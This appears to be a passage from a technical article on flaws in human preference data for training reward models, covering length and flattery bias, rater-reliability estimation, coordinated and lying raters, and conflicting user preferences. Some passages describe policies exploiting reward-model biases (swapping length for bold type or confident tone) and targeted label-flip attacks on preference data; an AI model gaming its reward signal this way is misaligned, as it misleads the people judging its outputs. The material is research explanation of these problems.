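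Regression does the same without special pairs. Liu and colleagues show that if a reward model scores an answer as a weighted sum of its features, fitting the model to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A developer can include length as a feature, estimate its weight, and leave that weight out when scoring new answers.

Matched pairs measure the bias correctly only if the padding is worthless and has the same effect in ordinary answers. For regression, the other features must capture everything good that tends to come with length. Suppose every extra 100 words usually adds a useful fact worth 0.3 units and a bias of 0.2. If the model has no other feature for useful facts, the regression gives length a weight of 0.5 per 100 words. Removing that whole weight also removes the value of the facts, so the policy learns to leave them out.

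*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews work by Bu and colleagues, who tried balancing the lengths of answers in the training data and, separately, giving the reward model its own output for length. Both methods weakened the link between reward and length, but they also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where raters favour the longer answer. That preference can be reasonable, for example when someone asks for a detailed travel plan.

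Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on questions with known answers, varying the length of the answers. Every model had a statistically significant length bias, though the direction varied. An older model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at their normal lengths, but it usually preferred the correct answer once the researchers had made that answer wordier. Newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness, sometimes preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. The paper's own correction, mechanistic reward shaping, reduced both kinds of bias without lowering accuracy. Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could tell when a preference for brevity had become an error.

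Other recent methods handle several nuisance features at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type, measures the overlap in wording between texts, and corrects the reward model as it scores answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's internal representation into features that should determine the reward and those that should not. On mathematical problems, the standard reward models it tested gave long answers lower scores, while the scores from its own method varied much less with length.

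Flattery is harder to count than formatting marks such as asterisks. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained reward models on data containing different amounts of flattery, then tested them on answers that were flattering but wrong. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model did worst on natural examples, especially when the training data contained a lot of flattery, and the paper's method did better. But the researchers already knew that flattery was the problem, so the result doesn't show whether the feedback alone would have revealed it.

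All these methods need somebody to name the nuisance or supply some other sign of what should not count. Even then, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalising one superficial feature can push the policy towards others, because reward models rely on several that go together. For example, if longer answers no longer raise its reward, a chatbot may turn to bold type or a confident tone. Some nuisances do not appear in the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible hypothesis to test, that raters' working conditions could shift their choices in a consistent direction, even when every rater works independently. Developers would need to record those conditions to correct for such a shift.

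### Correcting with a few trusted labels

Trusted labels can reveal a bias that nobody has named. The developer has experts judge a small random sample of the cases, measures how far the ordinary raters are off, and subtracts the difference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues worked out the statistics in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. They had in mind cheap predictions from a machine-learning model, but the same formula works for cheap labels from people:

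corrected average = average of all cheap labels − average of (cheap label − trusted label) on the trusted sample

Suppose volunteers judge 10,000 pairs of answers and choose the longer one 70% of the time. For another 400 pairs, drawn at random from the same pool, the developer collects judgements from both volunteers and experts. The volunteers choose the longer answer in 71% of these pairs and the experts in 55%, so the volunteers' measured error is 16 percentage points. Subtracting this from the original 70% gives a corrected figure of 54%.

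How much the volunteer labels help depends on how well they predict the expert ones. If volunteers and experts disagree on 20% of pairs, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 expert labels alone. Adding the 10,000 volunteer judgements therefore reduces the error only as much as adding about 140 expert labels would. If volunteers and experts disagree on 5% of pairs, always in the same direction, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, roughly the same as with 1,700 expert labels alone.

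The same subtraction works on a reward model's training error, not only on an average. The developer first computes the model's error on all the volunteers' labels. On the sample that experts also labelled, the developer subtracts the model's error on the volunteers' labels from its error on the experts' labels, then adds the difference to the first figure. Minimising this total trains the reward model towards the experts' judgements while still using the volunteers' data. With few expert labels, the correction is noisy.

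The method assumes that the trusted labels are right and that the trusted cases are representative. If experts answer only the questions they find interesting, the developer must also weight the labels to correct for that selection. If the experts are biased too, for example because they are lawyers who are impressed by citations, the correction replaces the volunteers' bias with theirs.

Training can also make a good sample out of date, because the policy may learn to write answers unlike any that the experts judged. The developer therefore has to keep collecting trusted labels on new answers.

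### Asking raters what other raters will say

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a method that needs no expert and no list of nuisances. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most people to say yes. Almost everyone therefore predicts a large majority for yes. The real majority is smaller, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular, meaning more popular than people predicted. Across a range of questions, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority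 vote.

Consider again the padded answer that won 58% of the votes although 60% of careful raters would have preferred the short one. Suppose that those who chose the padded answer expect 80% of raters to agree with them, while those who chose the short answer expect 60% to fall for the padding. The average prediction for the short answer is

0.58 × 20% + 0.42 × 40% = 28%

It actually received 42%, so the method picks it.

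The method relies on all raters knowing what share of the votes the short answer would get if it were better, and what share it would get if the padded one were. The short answer's share is higher when it really is better. Raters are not certain which answer is better, so their predictions fall between the two shares. If the short answer is better, its real share must therefore exceed the average prediction.

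This method fails when nobody has noticed the bias. The raters who watched the simulated hand through a single camera would have said that it was holding the object and predicted that everyone else would say so too. The vote would have matched the prediction, so comparing the two would not have revealed the bias. The method can also mislead on matters of taste. If 40% of users like a chatbot that jokes and people expect only 25% to, joking is surprisingly popular, but this shows only that the taste is more common than people thought.

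## Estimating how far to trust each rater

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right when all three are right (32.4% of the time), when the first rater and exactly one other are right (43.2%), or when only the two weaker raters are right (3.6%). The total is 79%, so the developer would get more accurate labels by using the first rater alone.

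If errors are independent and neither answer is more likely in advance, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is the log-odds:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The 90% rater gets a weight of 2.20 and the two 60% raters get 0.41 each. The answer with the larger total wins. The 60% raters have only 0.81 between them, so the 90% rater decides every question and the group is correct 90% of the time. It would take six 60% raters, all giving the same answer, to overrule the 90% rater. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is correct only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote for "left" counts slightly in favour of "right".

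These weights depend on each rater's accuracy, which a developer could measure with test questions. But several methods estimate it from the raters' ordinary answers, even when the correct answers are unknown.

### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were working on medical records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows a patient's true answer. Their method goes back and forth between the answers and the raters:

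1. Guess the correct answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they agree with those guesses.
3. Weight the votes by these accuracies, and work out how probable each answer now is.
4. Re-estimate the accuracies from those probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the three raters above answer a great many questions. Judged against the majority vote, they seem to be 82%, 76% and 76% accurate. The weaker two look better than they are because their votes help decide the majority. Their combined weight is still larger than the first rater's, so if the method picked the answer with the most weight, it would pick the same answers as before and the estimates would stop changing. The method avoids this by keeping a probability for each answer. When the first rater disagrees with the other two, it gives the first rater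 a 31% chance of being right, which changes the next estimates.

After six rounds, the estimates are 77%, 64% and 64%, and the first rater's vote outweighs the other two combined. With more rounds, they eventually settle at the true values of 90%, 60% and 60%. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure".

The full method estimates a table for each rater, rather than a single number, showing how often the rater gives each answer when each answer is true. For example, a rater who calls almost everything a tie will be right about most real ties but wrong about most other cases. The method can therefore learn to give little weight to this rater's "tie" answers and more weight to the answers where they choose a side.

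### Comparisons that share a set of scores

Dawid and Skene's method treats every question separately. But comparisons are connected, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C has also revealed something about A and C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, therefore added rater accuracy to the Bradley–Terry model. If η is the probability that a rater reports the true preference, then

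probability of answering "A" = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

where P is the usual Bradley–Terry probability. Suppose the picture of the gripper on the handle should win 80% of the time. A rater with η = 1 chooses it 80% of the time and one with η = 0.5 chooses it half the time, so the second rater's answers carry no information. A rater with η = 0 chooses it 20% of the time, and the method can recover the right preference by reversing their answers. To fit the model, Chen and colleagues hold the raters' accuracies fixed while they find the best scores, then hold the scores fixed while they find the best accuracies, and repeat.

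They tested this on 100 simulated objects with known scores. Ten simulated raters judged each of 400 pairs. The table gives the share of all pairs of objects that each method ordered correctly.

| Average accuracy of raters | All raters count equally | Accuracy estimated, starting from full trust | Accuracy estimated, starting from 5 known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
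| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |

The method works even when average accuracy is 50%, because some raters are much better than that and others much worse. At 33%, the method uses the bad raters as its standard, so it trusts their answers, reverses those of the good raters, and produces a ranking that is almost exactly upside down. Checking each rater on only five pairs with known answers is enough to correct the ranking's direction.

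The gain was smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues had 624 crowd workers compare passages from 491 documents and say which was harder to read. With 12,728 comparisons, their method put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores gave 67.0%. The workers were fairly good at the task, so estimating each one's reliability helped less.

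### Reliability from how answers vary together

Dawid and Skene's method can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is bad. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a way to estimate reliability without a first guess. Record each "left" as +1 and each "right" as −1, and measure the covariance of every two raters, which is how strongly their answers vary together. If errors are independent and each answer is correct half the time, then

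covariance of raters i and j = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

where p is a rater's accuracy. Two good raters agree often because both tend to follow the truth, whereas a rater who guesses has zero covariance with everyone.

In the example, the first rater has a covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with each of the others, who have a covariance of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with each other. A developer who sees only these covariances can calculate

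2p₁ − 1 = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8

and so p₁ = 90%. With more raters, the method looks for the one list of numbers whose products best reproduce the whole table of covariances. In linear algebra this list is the table's leading eigenvector, which is why the method is called spectral. The numbers then serve as voting weights. Here they are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.2, so the first rater again decides.

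Three raters with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same table of covariances, since the two minus signs in each pair cancel. Parisi and colleagues choose between the two solutions by assuming that most raters do better than chance.

One simulation used 100 classifiers, programs that answer yes-or-no questions, with accuracies between 30% and 80%. After 600 questions, the classifier with the largest weight was the most accurate at least 80% of the time. In a test that combined 33 machine-learning programs on 17 real datasets, the spectral answers were at least as good a starting point for the Dawid–Skene procedure as a majority vote.

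In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) used the spectral weights to train simulated robots from comparisons. For a walking task, they created 100 random crowds of 7 raters, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. Most raters had error rates between 15% and 40%. The spectral labels were more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by 0 to 4 percentage points, and nearly always more accurate than the best individual rater. The advantage grew as the raters became more unequal.

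Chhan and colleagues then trained agents with two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd because its spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate than its majority votes, and there agents trained on the spectral labels earned more reward in all three tasks. For the other crowd, the two kinds of label were about equally accurate and the difference in reward was small. They think small gains in accuracy compound, because each round of feedback shapes the behaviour that raters judge next.

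All the raters were simulated, and each had to label every comparison. The researchers based the raters' error rates on the Atari experiment described earlier, whose figures were for majority votes rather than individual workers.

### Using the agent's own experience as a check

Raters don't need to answer the same questions if there is something else to compare them with. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, used what the agent had learned from its own rewards. Their trainers call an action right or wrong. For each action in each state, the agent estimates the probability P that the action is the best one, using its own experience and the feedback so far. It then updates its estimate of the trainer's accuracy:

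new accuracy = (P × times called right + (1 − P) × times called wrong) / (all feedback on that action)

If a trainer has praised an action three times and criticised it once, and P is 0.9, the trainer's estimated accuracy is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/4 = 70%. The agent averages these estimates over the situations it meets. When it chooses an action, it multiplies the probabilities from its own policy by those implied by each trainer's feedback, so accurate trainers have more influence.

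Yamagata and colleagues tested this in a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies ranged from 20% to 90% and who responded 20% of the time. The estimates converged to the true accuracies, and the agent learned faster than one without feedback or one that assumed every trainer was 80% accurate. In separate runs with a single trainer, one who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to do the opposite of what the less accurate trainer advised.

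This requires a reward that the agent can already learn from, which many developers lack. If the reward is badly designed, even a good trainer will appear unreliable. Yamagata and colleagues suggest treating a trainer's poor score as a signal to check both the trainer and the reward.

### Trust that can become negative

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn how far to trust each rater at the same time as the reward model. Their formula multiplies the Bradley–Terry score gap by the rater's trust, α:

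probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (reward of A − reward of B)))

A positive α means the rater tends to agree with the reward model, zero means the answers are unrelated to it, and a negative α means the rater tends to prefer the worse option. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole and Agarwal, 2026) also estimates raters' competence together with scores, but for a fixed list of items, whereas Hosseini and colleagues score new behaviour as the agent produces it.

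After each comparison, trust changes by

learning rate × (answer − predicted probability) × reward gap

where the answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose A's predicted reward is 2 higher than B's and the rater's trust is 0.5, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 73%. If the rater chooses A, trust rises by 0.54 times the learning rate. If the rater chooses B, it falls by 1.46 times the learning rate. The researchers also rescale trust so that the largest value, ignoring signs, is always 1, and give raters with trust near zero less influence on the reward model.

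Their raters were simulated too, but each one labelled different comparisons. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four raters consistently favoured the worse behaviour. The new method succeeded about 85% of the time, against 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. A standard method that weighted all raters equally stayed near zero, and the best of the methods designed to filter out bad comparisons had about half the new method's success rate. On a running task, the new method scored about 800 and the other methods at most 570. The differences were smaller when the unreliable rater answered at random instead of favouring the worse behaviour.

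A consistently wrong rater can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, feedback from two reliable and three random raters produced a score of 263. Replacing one random rater with a consistently wrong one raised the score to 533. By 3,000 comparisons, this advantage had disappeared.

Using the same reward model, Hosseini and colleagues also tried estimating each rater's probability of reporting the true preference, as Chen and colleagues do. On the walking task, with two reliable raters, two random ones and one who was consistently wrong, this version learned more slowly than signed trust and levelled off at about 850, compared with 950.

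### Reliability estimates for language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to comparisons of chatbot answers. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, allows three true answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. In each round, it calculates

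probability that t is true ∝ how common t is × each rater's chance of giving their answer if t is true

It then recalculates each rater's table of chances from these probabilities. A rater's reliability is their average accuracy across the three kinds of answer.

After discarding likely ties, the method uses reliability again to weight the remaining comparisons in training. It measures agreement on a scale from 0, when the reliability-weighted votes split evenly, to 1, when everyone chooses the same side. A comparison's weight is ½(1 + tanh(agreement)), which runs from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote. A 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. Contested comparisons that aren't discarded as ties therefore count for more than half as much as unanimous ones.

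The new method discards many comparisons as ties. MultiPref, one of the two datasets, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters. The new method called 29% of them ties, while an unweighted combination of the raters' votes called 12% ties. Removing these doubtful cases may account for part of the improvement, but dropping the comparisons in which raters said they were least confident helped less.

Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref with DPO, a standard method for training a policy directly on comparisons. Using reliability estimates raised its win rate against a GPT-4 model from 35.6% to 38.3% on one benchmark, after a correction for length, and from 43.7% to 46.6% on a harder one. Across other models and training methods, the changes ranged from slight losses to large gains. The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse.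 In one case, ordinary training reduced a model's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, while the new method left it at 25.6%, still below its starting point.

That case used the second dataset, HelpSteer2, whose public version does not identify the raters. The researchers treated the first annotation on every comparison as one person's, the second as another's, and so on, so any gains there can't come from knowing how reliable each individual is.

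Most collections of comparisons have only one answer per pair, so raters never judge the same thing. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, compare each answer with the predictions of the language model they are training. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability p, and the rater's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

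Each rater's reliability is then the average w of their labels. Suppose a rater who is 80% reliable chooses an answer that the model gives a 10% chance of being better. Then w is 31%, and training moves the model towards the answer that the rater rejected. Cao and colleagues report win-rate gains of up to 7.0 percentage points in tests with two language models and four training methods.

They also prove that the method can recover raters' true reliability, but the proof assumes that the language model already predicts true preferences perfectly. If the model has instead learned to prefer long answers, a careful rater who chooses a short one will look mistaken.

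### Raters who share a bias earn more trust

Because these methods estimate reliability from agreement, a bias that only some raters share can make the result worse than a simple vote.

Suppose three careful raters are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and two others always choose the longer answer, which is better 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 72% of the time. When the Dawid–Skene method scores each rater against that vote, the two who follow length appear 85% accurate and the careful raters 69%. The two who follow length therefore get weights of 1.71 each, for a total of 3.42, compared with 2.45 for the three careful raters combined. The longer answer then wins every time, and the group's accuracy falls to 60%, whereas a majority vote of the careful raters alone would have been right 78% of the time.

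A method that assumes raters make mistakes independently can pick the wrong answer even when it knows each rater's true accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three language-model judges, two of which share training data and tend to make the same mistakes. The method goes wrong because it counts those two judges' votes as separate evidence. This may help explain why Kohli gained so little from weighting nine language-model judges by accuracy.

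Two recent methods for language-model judges account for shared errors. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors, such as wordiness or formality, that can influence all the judges. *JABER* (2026) checks existing labels by jointly estimating the chance that a label is correct and the chance that the judges share a bias, so agreement does not automatically count as evidence for the label. Both are more realistic than assuming that judges err independently, but the developer still needs outside knowledge to tell which shared factor is quality and which is wordiness.

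### When most raters are wrong

The assumption that most raters beat chance is easier to meet, but violating it can reverse the learned reward. Reversing both the reward model and the trust placed in each rater leaves every predicted answer the same, so the data fit both versions equally well. Hosseini and colleagues measured how often their method picks the right version, using ten simulated raters and every possible mix of reliable, random and consistently wrong ones. When reliable raters outnumbered wrong ones, it succeeded in about 99% of runs. With equal numbers it did little better than chance, and with more wrong raters than reliable ones it learned the opposite of the true reward.

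The reward model's initial scores also matter. Hosseini and colleagues begin with a model that scores everything equally, so the first comparisons act as a vote. With three reliable raters and one wrong one, this led to the correct reward in all 200 runs. When they started from large random scores, only 36% of runs succeeded, because the method began by trusting whichever raters agreed with those scores.

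A developer can avoid this dependence by checking raters on questions with known answers, as Chen and colleagues did with five pairs per rater. Such questions can also expose a shared bias, but only if they include cases where the bias leads to the wrong answer. If the longer answer is correct in every test question, raters who simply choose the longer answer will get every question right.

### Raters who give only a few answers

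Luck strongly affects accuracy estimates based on few answers. For a rater who is right 70% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points after 20 answers and 20 points after five. About 8% of raters who are 60% accurate will get five out of five right. If we took their estimated accuracy of 100% literally, they would get infinite weight and nobody could outvote them.

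This happens in practice. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for such models, notes that the usual Dawid–Skene procedure often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in the original 1979 paper. In the reading experiment, where each worker could give at most 40 answers, Chen and colleagues' method rated about half the workers as perfect. Huang and colleagues saw errors in the other direction. Some MultiPref raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few comparisons.

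The standard remedy is a prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards what is typical. For example, the developer can add ten imaginary answers to every rater's record, seven right and three wrong. A rater with five correct answers out of five then scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. The estimate for someone with 500 real answers hardly changes. But a prior makes newcomers look average, whether or not they are, so a system whose raters mostly answer once or twice will weight them almost equally, as an ordinary vote does.

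The spectral method also requires two raters to answer the same questions, because otherwise their covariance can't be estimated. If each rater answers 20 questions chosen at random from 1,000, any two will share 0.4 questions on average. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit data with so little overlap.

Methods that connect comparisons through a shared set of scores work better. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues divided 4,000 answers among pairs in different ways, with 100 raters giving about 40 answers each. When 20 raters judged each of 200 pairs, the method put 79% of all pairs in the right order. When one rater judged each of 4,000 pairs, it reached 96%. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model also improved, from 75% to 85%, so covering more pairs accounted for much of the gain.

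### Deliberately false feedback

A rater who always lies is fairly easy to deal with, because methods that allow negative weights can reverse their answers. Intermittent lying is harder to counter. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who gave the wrong answer at random on a quarter or half of all comparisons, the method's trust in that rater ended up near zero or slightly positive. The method still learned the correct reward because the other three raters were reliable, but it could no longer turn the lies into useful information.

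An attacker can do more damage by choosing when to lie. Imagine a rater who answers 95% of questions correctly and lies only about one company's products, which make up the other 5%. A single reliability score gives this rater a weight of 2.94, while two honest raters who are each 80% accurate have a combined weight of 2.77. The attacker can therefore overrule both of them on every question about that company. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes such targeted false labels from random noise, and notes that there are still few defences against them for models trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

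Parisi and colleagues also studied what they call a cartel, a group of raters who coordinate to try to push the result towards the same target. If the target is unrelated to the truth and there are enough questions, the cartel has no effect on the spectral method's result as long as the sum of (2p − 1)² is larger over the honest raters than over the cartel. For a cartel member, p is how reliably they follow the target. In their simulations, the method still gave nearly perfect answers when a cartel made up 20% of the classifiers.

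A cartel can be much smaller if its members always vote for its target. Twenty honest raters who are each 70% accurate have a sum of 20 × 0.4² = 3.2. Three cartel members have a sum of 3, so the method ignores them and is right about 97% of the time. A fourth member raises the cartel's sum to 4, and the method then follows the cartel and ignores the honest raters, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A simple majority vote of the same 24 people would still be right about 91% of the time.

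Raters may also misreport their preferences to pull the final policy towards their own goals, as *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Others may honestly want something different from the majority, but their answers can look the same as a saboteur's. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could give such raters negative trust, and training would then move the agent away from what those raters want.

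## When raters disagree because they want different things

Methods that estimate reliability assume that every question has one right answer, so they cannot represent a rater who understands the question but wants something else.

Suppose nine users of a chatbot like short answers, six like long ones, and each user picks the kind they like 90% of the time. Starting from a majority vote, the Dawid–Skene method treats the larger group's taste as the truth. It estimates that the nine are 90% accurate and the six are 10% accurate, which gives them weights of 2.20 and −2.20. When one of the six votes for a long answer, the method counts that vote in favour of the short one.

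A mistake is a vote that the rater would take back if somebody pointed out the problem. Someone who tapped the wrong button or overlooked an invented fact would take it back, but a user who likes long answers would not. Comparison data doesn't show which raters would change their votes. The pattern of disagreement helps only a little. Careless mistakes are scattered, while people with a common goal disagree with the majority on the same questions, but so do people with a common bias.

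### How pooled comparisons settle a conflict

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. The company behind it asks users which answers they prefer, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

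We can put numbers on a case like this. Answer A leaves the grant out and answer B explains it. To 60% of users, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. To the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. If nobody makes a mistake, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B. But the average values are

A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

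More comparisons would not help, because a click shows which answer a user prefers but not how strongly. If B were worth only 0.1 to the smaller group, the clicks would be identical, but A would then be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They call a fact such as family income "hidden context" when it affects raters' answers but the reward model doesn't receive it. Their main theorem is that Bradley–Terry training then ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The two rankings agree because the best-fitting scores correctly predict each option's average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The theorem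 assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give any option any score.

The Borda count is a majority vote when there are two options, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose answer C is a copy of B full of spelling mistakes. Everyone prefers B to C, and the smaller group still prefers C to A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
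|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although 60% of users prefer A to either of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to rank first an option that beats every other head to head. Here the failure happens to help the students who need the grant. But it came from adding a bad answer that nobody would choose, so the result depends on which answers the developer includes.

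Raters can also exploit the rule. If the larger group falsely claims to prefer the misspelled C to B, B's count drops to 40%, C's rises to 50% and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport what they want.

Pooling does recover the ranking by average value when hidden differences make each option's value vary independently and with the same distribution, as random error might. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because users differ by 10 points over B and only 1 over A. The Borda count depends on each person's ranking of the options, so it gives little extra weight to strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this may sometimes be desirable, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

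### Learning a range of scores

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

probability that a rater prefers A = Φ((μ of A − μ of B) / √(σ² of A + σ² of B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ means that something outside the text, such as who is judging or by what standard, changes how people rate the answer. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this spread need not shrink as data accumulate.

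Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained the reward model without labels for which standard applied. When they trained on each half separately, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for one half and 77% for the other. On the combined data, the text accounted for only 53%, so the model had detected the conflict without those labels.

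On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did so 13% of the time. On harmless prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. These figures describe how reward models rank answers, and a chatbot trained with these models might behave differently.

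Judging an answer by its worst reception makes sense when the worst case is a harmful answer. In the grant case, it would penalise any answer that one group disliked, however much the other group needed it. The distribution also comes from comparisons, so it can't show that B is worth 10 rather than 0.1 to the smaller group.

### Finding a minority in the feedback

Chhan and colleagues tested whether feedback could reveal which group each rater belonged to. They simulated 15 raters judging a one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. The robot trained on the average of the two goals. At two points in training, the researchers recorded 100 attempts, had every rater judge 100 pairs, and computed each rater's weight by the spectral method.

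After 25,000 training steps, the weights of the two groups fell on opposite sides of a line near zero. After 100,000 steps, the groups were indistinguishable. By then, attempts that did well on speed also did well on height, so raters with different goals preferred the same attempts.

The researchers repeated the test with 150 raters, split 110 to 40. At the earlier point, a clustering program that was not given the number of groups found two. Combining the votes within each group gave labels with an error rate of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. At the later point, the program found only one group.

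A developer who looks for minority preferences only at the end of training could therefore conclude that everyone wants the same thing. That mistake would have done no harm here, because the robot had learned to satisfy both groups. But an agent trained only on majority votes might seldom jump high, which would give raters who prefer high jumps little chance to show it.

Real raters have proved harder to tell apart than synthetic ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a method that learns one direction of preference for the whole population and another for each user. On synthetic data with built-in individual tastes, a user's own direction predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of real people's preferences, the difference was about zero. Adding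 an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so the method had enough data per person to detect a strong preference. Real individual preferences may be weaker, or may take a form that the method misses.

### Five rules and their costs

A developer who knows exactly what each group wants still has to decide what the chatbot will do. Suppose there is also a compromise, answer D, which covers the usual material and ends with a one-line link to the grant. It is worth 0.6 to the larger group and 6 to the smaller one. Assume that both groups would rate D as helpful and that each would reject the other's favourite. The table compares what happens when A, B and D are available.

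| Rule | Answer chosen | Average value | Value to the group that gets least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | A | 0.6 | 0 |
| Highest average | B | 4.0 | 0 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | D | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Separate answers | A for one group, B for the other | 4.6 | 1 |
| Agreement across groups | D | 2.8 | 0.6 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues consider average value a natural and often desirable target. Calculating it requires measuring how much each person cares, on a scale that means the same for everyone. If users report their own numbers, they can gain by exaggerating. The larger group could make A win by claiming that A is worth 7 to them.

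MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) tries to protect the worst-off group by raising the lowest value that anyone receives. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gives some reason to worry about neglected groups. It found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes. But the MaxMin rule can sacrifice a great deal of value to help a small group. Suppose 99% of users value one answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0.5, while everyone values a second answer at 0.6. The rule chooses the second. Chhan and colleagues also object that such methods often require the developer to specify the number of groups in advance, and usually offer no way to weight the groups differently.

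Training separate models for different users or groups avoids the compromise. Cobot, an early example in an online chat world, learned a separate policy for each user. *ComPO* (2024) tailors a language model's answers to Reddit communities. When someone on a conservative forum asked for a news source that was right about 90% of the time, the standard model recommended CNN, the New York Times and the BBC, among others. The tailored model recommended Reason, National Review, Bloomberg and Fox News, and raters unanimously preferred its answer. But the question was partly about accuracy, and the community's approval doesn't show which outlets are accurate.

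Separate models also need enough feedback from each person or group. Chhan and colleagues cite one personalised method that used 7,500 comparisons per user. Some decisions can't be personalised, such as whether to attach a public correction to a post that everyone sees.

Requiring agreement suits shared decisions. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that takes the written opinions of a small group and drafts a statement the group is likely to endorse. The largest system of this kind uses ratings from people who never meet.

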